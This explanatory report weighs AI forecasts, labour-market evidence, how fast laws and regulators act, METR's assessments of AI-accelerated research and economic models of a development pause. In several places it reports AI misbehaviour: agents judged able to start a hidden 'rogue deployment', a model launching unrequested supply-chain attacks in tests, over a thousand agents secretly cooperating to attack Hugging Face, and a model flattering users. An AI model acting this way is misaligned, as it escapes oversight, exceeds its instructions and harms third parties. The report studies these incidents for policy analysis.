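Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of these jobs disappeared. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not to help with the work.

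Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work is a better explanation. Beginners are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly at home, so firms with many remote staff have reason to hire experienced people. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the ones AI can affect (rank correlation 0.77), so a researcher who looks only at AI may mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

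They tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires by 2025. When the researchers estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

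Other studies support them. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune. Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI. The timing also suggests that AI was not the original cause. Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

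Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. They also had access to Lambert and Schindler's figures on remote work by occupation, so a different measure of remote work is unlikely to be the whole reason for the disagreement. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied the number of young employees, while Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler's data also stop in 2025, and the gap in the payroll data kept widening until mid-2026.

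Neither team claims to have settled the question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market. Remote work seems the better explanation for why the decline began, while AI is a more plausible explanation for why it continued into 2026. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming suggests that the two causes may be connected, because remote work broke junior jobs into digital tasks that AI could later take over.

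This uncertainty makes past forecasts harder to judge. Someone who predicted in 2022 that AI would soon reduce junior hiring may have been right about the trend but wrong about its cause, which would make their next forecast less trustworthy.

Employers have mixed expectations about how AI will affect their hiring. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes a survey by the German economic research institute ZEW, in which 63% of firms expected AI to have no effect on their hiring of entry-level staff over the next two years, 31% expected to hire fewer, and 5.5% expected to hire more. The researchers had predicted that AI would increase demand for experienced workers, but more firms expected a decrease (25%) than an increase (10%). Firms with falling revenue were much more likely to say that AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, so some managers may be blaming AI for ordinary business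 problems.

Hiring plans can also change within months. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), American employers planned in autumn to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring they planned to hire 5.6% more.

### How well developers forecast their own products

AI companies know more than anyone else about their models and customers, so their forecasts are a useful test of how much that knowledge helps with prediction. In one of the better forecasts, a team led by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI rated in 2023 how much language models could affect the tasks in each occupation. Software developers and technical writers came near the top, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. Programming did become one of the first and largest uses of AI. But the ratings cover only which jobs AI could affect, not whether those jobs would grow or shrink.

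Amodei made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions by American developers on GitHub. Their data end in 2024, so this was roughly the level before his forecast. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it added to its own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Even at a company with strong reasons to use AI, the 90% level was at least eight months late. Still, the share rose so much that a forecast of little change would have been less accurate than Amodei's.

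The forecast could also come true without transforming the software industry, because AI's share of code is a poor guide to output or jobs. If a developer writes as many lines by hand as before while AI increases the total 17-fold, as in Demirer and colleagues' study, AI writes about 94% of the code. Yet the developer publishes only about 30% more releases.

Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output. Many programmers now use agents, but whether output has materially changed depends on how one measures it. In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents that work alongside developers raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

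Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In March 2026 American unemployment was still close to 4%, and 5.6% among recent graduates. His forecast could still come true, since the period runs until 2030, but the payroll evidence so far shows a problem confined to young workers in certain occupations. The range of dates was too wide for a government to know whether to prepare for 2026 or for the end of the decade.

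Companies have a strong financial reason to predict demand accurately, because they must order computing capacity well in advance. Anthropic still underestimated it badly. The French technology site Clubic reported in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. If these are compound rates, Anthropic expected demand to multiply by about 1.8 in the quarter, but it roughly tripled, ending nearly 70% above plan.

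OpenAI erred in the other direction. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that the company aimed to reach a billion users over the following year. In late February 2026 OpenAI reported just over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. The miss was fairly small, since the number had roughly tripled in the meantime. Targets are also partly meant to motivate staff and investors, and some chief executives' predictions also serve as advertising or warnings.

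### Effects that forecasters foresaw, and those they missed

People in the industry foresaw that AI would change programming early and that demand for AI would grow very fast. Their mistakes were mostly about dates and amounts, and went in both directions. Anthropic planned for too little demand, and the date its chief executive gave for AI-written code was too early, so assuming that developers exaggerate is not enough to correct their forecasts. Many people also expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, but it is too early to count this as a correct forecast because researchers still disagree about how much AI has reduced such hiring.

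Bottlenecks were foreseeable in principle, because economists had described since at least 1993 how one weak stage can limit a whole production process. Even so, the economists in METR's trial predicted a larger time saving than the programmers did. To predict the saving accurately, they needed to know how much time people would lose checking and correcting AI's work, which the theory did not specify.

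On average, every group that METR asked failed to foresee any slowdown, and the programmers failed to notice it even after it had happened. METR also did not anticipate that developers would become so attached to AI that, a few months later, METR could no longer run the same experiment properly. These surprises concerned people's behaviour, so better forecasts of what models can do would not have prevented them.

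Governments can at least correct mistaken forecasts about AI's effects on work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month, so a government can see a growing problem while most workers still have their jobs. Nobody has comparable data on novices attempting dangerous biology, so an attack could be the first clear sign that a forecast underestimated the risk.

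## What governments know and how fast they act

Governments can tolerate poor forecasts if they notice and correct their mistakes before much harm follows. Whether they can do this depends on how fast models improve compared with how fast officials find out and respond.

### How fast models improve

The usual measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizons of leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (which it rounds to seven months), every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Someone can therefore make progress look faster or slower by choosing a different starting date.

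METR's estimates also depend on its choice of tasks. It made these estimates after expanding its set from 170 tasks to 228. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. The new set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. The best models now complete some of the hardest tasks, so their upper limit is hard to find. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human testers were few and unrepresentative, and that the tasks are too artificial because they rarely involve other people, scarce resources or costly mistakes.

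Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration after 2024 may come from the scale itself.

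In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. Models also designed tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

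Records from inside the companies also show much shorter time horizons on real work than public benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from the benchmarks are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

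OpenAI's own *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more impressive account, reporting that agents' success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Both accounts can be true because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. An agent can complete nearly half of three-hour tasks and still fail one in five 15-minute tasks.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work doubled every four months, it would reach the benchmark's present level in 20 months. Naam doubts it will, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle this, but it is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of what agents can do unsupervised.

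### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. Legislators added such rules before adopting the Act in 2024. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

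American states moved faster. New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which covers developers of frontier models, in March 2025, and the governor signed it that December. California's SB 53 took effect a year after it was introduced, but the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Counting from that bill, California also took about two years.

| Law | Proposed | Signed or adopted | Duties apply | Time from proposal |
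|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 51 months, or 63 to the first possible fine |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 months |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

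A time horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months. If a law takes two years, the horizon grows in that time by a factor of about 11 if it doubles every seven months, 64 if it doubles every four months, and about 300 if it doubles every 89 days, METR's fastest rate. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when legislators started work, the best model by the time anyone had to comply could do tasks of about 11, 64 or 300 hours.

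This arithmetic can be checked against New York's law. The month before the bill was introduced, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 60 minutes. By June 2026, half a year before the law was due to take effect, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. That is an elevenfold rise in 16 months, or a doubling about every four and a half months.

A time horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as dangerous, and some laws still work as models improve, such as a duty to report accidents, which applies to any model. Rules tied to a particular test or amount of training compute can go out of date quickly, although the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law.

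Officials can also act quickly when they already have the power. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT under a 2018 privacy law in March 2023, four months after its release. China's rules on generative AI services went from draft to in force in about four months that year. But these rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover an accident during internal testing.

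### What companies have to disclose

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) observes that the public has learned about AI's risks mainly from the companies that sell it.

The new laws partly change this. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

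The deadlines for reporting incidents start only when a company discovers an incident, which took OpenAI weeks in the Medicare case. Governments also learn little from these reports about models that cause no incident. California requires companies to provide regular summaries of their own assessments of the risks from using models internally, but a state official cannot tell from a summary how well the evidence supports it.

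More detailed information has gone to a private organisation, METR. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that the agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without human knowledge.

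METR can do this only with the companies' consent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but says that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. METR's capacity is also limited. It warns on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, that it measures some models late and skips others.

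### What government testers can do

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can measure dangerous abilities itself. It opened in November 2023 and has a budget of roughly £66 million a year. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, it had found that progress was faster than its earlier trend.

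The institute has also tested a model before release with some of its safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other programs depend on) in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. Ministers could learn from this, without relying on OpenAI's word, that the newer model was both more capable and more likely to exceed its instructions.

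But the institute tests the leading companies' unreleased models by agreement, and a company can decline. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing. Because the institute depends on the companies' goodwill, it may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass them, though the figures for Astra suggest that it has not been timid.

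Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also worked with developers by voluntary agreement, but it started with much less money. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. The centre can test models without permission if their developers have published the weights, so it can examine a Chinese model released this way more freely than an unreleased American one. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions.

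Test results are of little use to legislators who cannot interpret them. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and 2023, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, though a majority favoured government oversight. The survey is only weak evidence about national legislators today, because it covered local officials and predates the present debate. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of American adults and 53% of AI experts had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

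### Has AI started to speed up its own development?

If AI speeds up AI research, models will pull further ahead of the law even if legislators work as fast as before. Anthropic's threshold for this speedup is the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to make its models harder to steal by then, and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development.

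Outsiders have found it hard to establish how close the threshold is. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a weak survey of its staff. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company gave a central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but a legislator reading it would have learned much less than the company knew. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July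 models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which measures its models with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

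METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 would come from AI and 0.2 from everything else. Training compute had not grown any faster than before, so METR ruled that out as the cause. Staff told the evaluators that AI still worked mainly as an assistant and made few contributions entirely by itself. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR sensibly gave these guesses very little weight, because programmers in its 2025 trial had badly misjudged their own productivity.

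There are several reasons to doubt the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves most. According to Infobae, METR warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding weakens the case that AI was the main cause, though it does not directly contradict METR, because training compute is only one of a company's expenses.

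METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators had found most informative, so readers cannot settle the matter. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up, ETV Bharat reports. If so, publishing them would worsen the danger they concern, but this is a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that is bound to secrecy.

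OpenAI's figures suggest a more modest role for AI. By October, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. OpenAI says people are still central to the work. It also thinks laboratories should have to publish such indicators, which would let governments compare companies and spot a change within months.

There is fairly good evidence that AI now speeds up research at one leading company, and weaker evidence that it has doubled the pace. There is no public evidence that AI is improving itself without human involvement. Even a moderate effect would matter for legislation. If the pace of the whole industry doubled, a four-month doubling time would shrink to two months, and a law that took two years to pass would span twelve doublings instead of six.

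Developers also do this work out of public view. METR examined three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, and according to Rodriguez, all three were better than any model the public had seen.

### Acting too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

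The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 governments, calls a similar problem in AI the "evidence dilemma". It warns that measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while a government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed, because abilities can appear quickly. Collingridge's emphasis was slightly different. He worried mostly that a technology would become entrenched, whereas a dangerous ability can do harm before anyone depends on it.

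Amodei cites Collingridge's dilemma to explain why Anthropic asked only for transparency laws at first. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now considers the risks clear enough for mandatory outside testing, and thinks policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. The EU's experience partly supports his early caution about detailed laws, because the Commission's first draft did not cover general-purpose models. But the EU revised the draft before adopting it, so starting early was still useful.

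The argument is weaker when a developer makes it, because a company can say that it is too early to regulate until its products are widely used, and then say that it is too late. Amodei has at least changed his position as the evidence changed, but a government needs its own way to decide when it knows enough, based on information that the company does not control.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong, and choosing technologies that leave room for such decisions. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, his advice favours giving a regulator powers it can tighten or relax, rather than writing today's best test into law. It also favours collecting data before anyone knows which numbers will matter. A temporary halt would instead slow the technology to give people time to learn about its effects, but this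 works only if they learn what they need during the halt.

### The argument that adoption is slow enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, deny that governments face an emergency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the slower steps of building useful products, getting people to adopt them and reorganising work around them. They give the example of factories, which took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines. They also cite 2024 research in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

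They argue that AI will affect society only as fast as people adopt it, which leaves time for ordinary laws, courts and regulators to respond. In areas such as medicine, where mistakes can cause serious harm, existing safety rules already slow adoption. They recommend making society more resilient, for instance by strengthening defences against hacking, because that helps whether or not the most pessimistic forecasts are right. They also want governments to collect better evidence on how people use AI and where it fails.

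This argument is persuasive about jobs and productivity. It fits the finding that AI increased the amount of code programmers wrote far more than the number of releases they made. METR's November results also support it, since work that requires judgment should be slower to automate. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

The argument is much weaker for dangers that do not depend on wide adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. One group of attackers can use a model to break into hospitals while most firms are still deciding whether to buy it. AI companies also adopt their own models immediately, so AI's slow spread through the economy does little to delay its use in AI research.

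Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders will use the same tools, and that a single break-in is not a catastrophe. This is true so far, and a government that funds testers and repairs its own software will be in a much better position than one that does neither. But Services Australia failed to notice an agent in its own portal, so ordinary public bodies may not yet have such defences. Slow adoption gives governments time to deal with economic effects, but much less time to deal with hacking, and perhaps none to deal with what happens inside a laboratory.

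### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

President Trump opposes a slowdown, and his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed what the Associated Press described as a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei nevertheless sees an earlier executive order as a small step towards a larger role for government.

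Congress has argued mainly about who should regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but attempts to override state laws have continued. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), states were still leading AI regulation on 30 November 2026, though calls for new federal restrictions were growing after the midterm elections. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states may exceed. If Congress instead overrode the state laws and put little in their place, American officials could know less than they do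 now.

China's government has publicly rejected a slowdown. White reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, accused American companies of "fearmongering" in response to Amodei's proposal. But Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, said AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information, and called for stronger protections. China's leaders seem to take some of the risks seriously, but they worry at least as much about losing political control as about losing control of a model.

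## Whether waiting would reduce the danger

Poor foresight and slow governments do not by themselves justify a pause. The argument for one needs four premises:

1. Developers and governments cannot foresee well enough what more powerful models will do.
2. Some of the possible mistakes are irreversible.
3. Waiting would improve people's understanding of the models, or their protection against them.
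4. The improvement would be worth more than what people lose by waiting.

Ignorance of a technology's effects is not enough to justify waiting, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of doing harm of 50. Going ahead has an expected value of 9 − 5, or 4. Suppose also that waiting a year reduces the value by 1. If the year reveals which outcome is coming, society can go ahead only in the good case, so waiting has an expected value of 9 − 1, or 8. If the year reveals nothing, society faces the same gamble a year later, so waiting has an expected value of only 3 and going ahead at once is better. If society can withdraw the technology after suffering harm of only 2, going ahead at once has an expected value of 9 − 0.2, or 8.8, which is better than waiting even if the year would reveal the outcome. Waiting is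 the better choice only in the first case, although people are equally ignorant at the start of all three.

The signatories of the 2023 letter avoided part of this problem by putting the burden of proof on developers. If developers may proceed only once people are confident that the effects will be positive, a government can stop them without showing that waiting helps. But if waiting does not help, people will never become confident and the halt will be permanent. Anyone who wants a pause instead of a ban therefore has to explain what the extra time would achieve.

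Most of the known mistakes with AI have been reversible. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and Services Australia took its portal offline. But nobody can recall a model's weights after a developer has published them, or revive people killed by an engineered virus. The premise about irreversible mistakes mainly concerns what more capable models could do.

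### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because its supporters could not say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do all of these things, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. It would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

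Research on emergent misalignment partly supports him. Betley's team found a weaker effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in newer models, so researchers with only the older model would have had less to study. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack also learned how more than a thousand agents can cooperate in secret, which they could hardly have learned from the models of 2023.

But Amodei's question had better answers in 2023 than he acknowledges. Policymakers could have spent the six months setting up the rules and regulators that the signatories wanted, which did not require better models. Some useful alignment research does not need frontier models either. Nadaf traced misalignment to a small part of a 14-billion-parameter model, and Haseeb and Tahir worked with a 3-billion-parameter model.

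A developer could use the argument that better models make better subjects to postpone every slowdown, because next year's models will probably be more informative than this year's. Amodei avoids this problem by adding that the danger is now close. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right on both points, developers have a short period in which models are capable enough to study but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can reliably predict how long this period will last, because developers and outside experts have often got such forecasts wrong.

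### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

A pause gives people time to learn about AI, but only in ways that don't require scaling it further. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, in which people find out about a technology by developing or deploying more of it, from learning by waiting, in which they find out more as time passes while its scale stays the same. OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion by waiting, since it was reviewing the records of old runs and needed no new model. It discovered through learning by doing that its agents would cooperate secretly in large numbers.

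Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, built a mathematical model of how a regulator should handle a technology whose effects are uncertain. In each period a firm chooses a level of technology, which it can raise but never lower. The technology is either good or bad for society, and neither the firm nor the regulator knows which. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it does not bear all the harm or because it captures a large share of the gains. The regulator can tax or forbid any choice the firm makes.

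They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level of technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It adjusts the cap as it learns more, and the firm pays no tax as long as its technology stays below the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better worst-case result than the cap, whatever the firm knows and however willing it is to take risks. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the cap works as well as having the regulator steer the technology itself, which is the best the regulator could do. If the firm knows more, it may choose to go slower than the cap allows so that it can still stop if bad news arrives. Society is more cautious than the firm, so a delay that is worthwhile for the firm is also worthwhile for society. They also prove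 that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

The theorems do not show that the limit should be low. If the regulator learned nothing from the passage of time alone, and nobody could use that time to reduce the harm, there would be no reason to delay a worthwhile step. A full pause is the special case in which the best limit stays constant for a while. This happens only if the regulator expects to learn enough by waiting to make up for the delayed benefits. The proofs also assume a single firm with no rivals and a regulator that can measure the level of technology and enforce the limit.

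In an extension of their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo let people use the time to make a bad technology safe. They assume that this never gets easier as the technology grows, and they find that an adaptive speed limit is again the best policy. Their assumption is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that more capable models make safety research more productive. If he is right, slowing down too early could also delay the safety work.

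### Gan's model of a pause

Whether waiting reduces the danger depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) centres on this number. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms the top human experts at virtually all mental work. The catastrophe in his model is an irreversible loss of human control.

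Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from running a model of a given capability, and it accumulates every month the model is in use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly. A developer that takes twice as long to reach the same capability therefore faces the same total step hazard but more state hazard. Going slowly increases the danger unless people use the extra time to make models safer.

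The hazard per month, λ, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and v is how fast F is rising. h(F) is the state hazard per month, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. In the basic version, knowledge never becomes outdated, so a month of research lowers the hazard from every later model.

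Adding up λ over all the months gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A cumulative hazard of 1.386 gives a probability of 75%, because e^(−1.386) is 0.25.

Gan then asks how a pause of δ months changes H if development afterwards continues exactly as it would have done:

change in H = −[(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m] × (mA − w)

Here m is the safety knowledge gained per month of the pause, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of the model that people keep running while they wait. The product mA is the benefit of a month's research, so a pause reduces the risk only if mA is larger than w. The expression in square brackets is the length of the pause in effective months. It is less than δ because the hazard shrinks as knowledge accumulates.

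In Gan's main example, m is 0.0861, so each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so a month of waiting lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117. A 12-month pause counts as 7.48 effective months and lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511. This reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

Gan built the fall to 40% into the model, so it is not evidence that a pause works. He took both percentages from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group put the risk at 75% at full speed, and at about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan assumed that such a system would equal a year's pause, then chose the value of m that made the answer 40%. He says that the magnitudes are judgments and that nobody has measured how much safety research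 reduces the hazard.

The starting figure is also well above most estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the other figures were scaled in proportion, the same pause would lower it to about 4%. The relative reduction would be larger, about 60% instead of 47%, but the risk would fall by only 6 percentage points instead of 35, leaving a much smaller benefit to weigh against the drawbacks of waiting.

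### When safety research achieves little

The table shows the results of Gan's formula for a 12-month pause with other values of m and the full-speed risk still at 75%.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's example | Later hazard removed per month | Cumulative hazard with the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 15.8% | 0.19 | 17% |
| Same | 8.3% | 0.51 | 40% |
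| Half | 4.2% | 0.85 | 57% |
| A quarter | 2.1% | 1.10 | 67% |
| A tenth | 0.9% | 1.28 | 72% |
| Zero | 0% | 1.41 | 76% |

A year's pause could therefore remove most of the danger or slightly increase it, depending on how productive research is during the pause, which nobody knows. An early pause in which research achieves nothing adds less than one percentage point to the risk, because Gan assumes that the first model is far less dangerous than later ones. Research at only 2% of the productivity in his example would be enough for an early pause to avoid increasing the risk.

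A pause helps less if it comes late, because the model that people keep running is already dangerous and there is less remaining hazard that new knowledge could prevent. In Gan's 18-month scenario, waiting a month increases the risk from month 15.9 onward.

Slowing down without stopping can also be harmful if safety research fails. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research from 50% of a developer's computing power to 7.7%, which extends the period from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with every model, including the most dangerous ones. This matters for Amodei's proposal to slow the growth of capabilities because it relies on developers using the time well.

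The effect of a pause also depends heavily on how the developer uses its computers. The risk falls to 40% if safety research keeps its usual 5% share of computing power. If the developer moves the computers it had used for capability research to safety research, that share rises to 55% and the risk falls to 15%. The risk falls this far even though Gan assumes diminishing returns, with eleven times the computing power making learning only about twice as fast.

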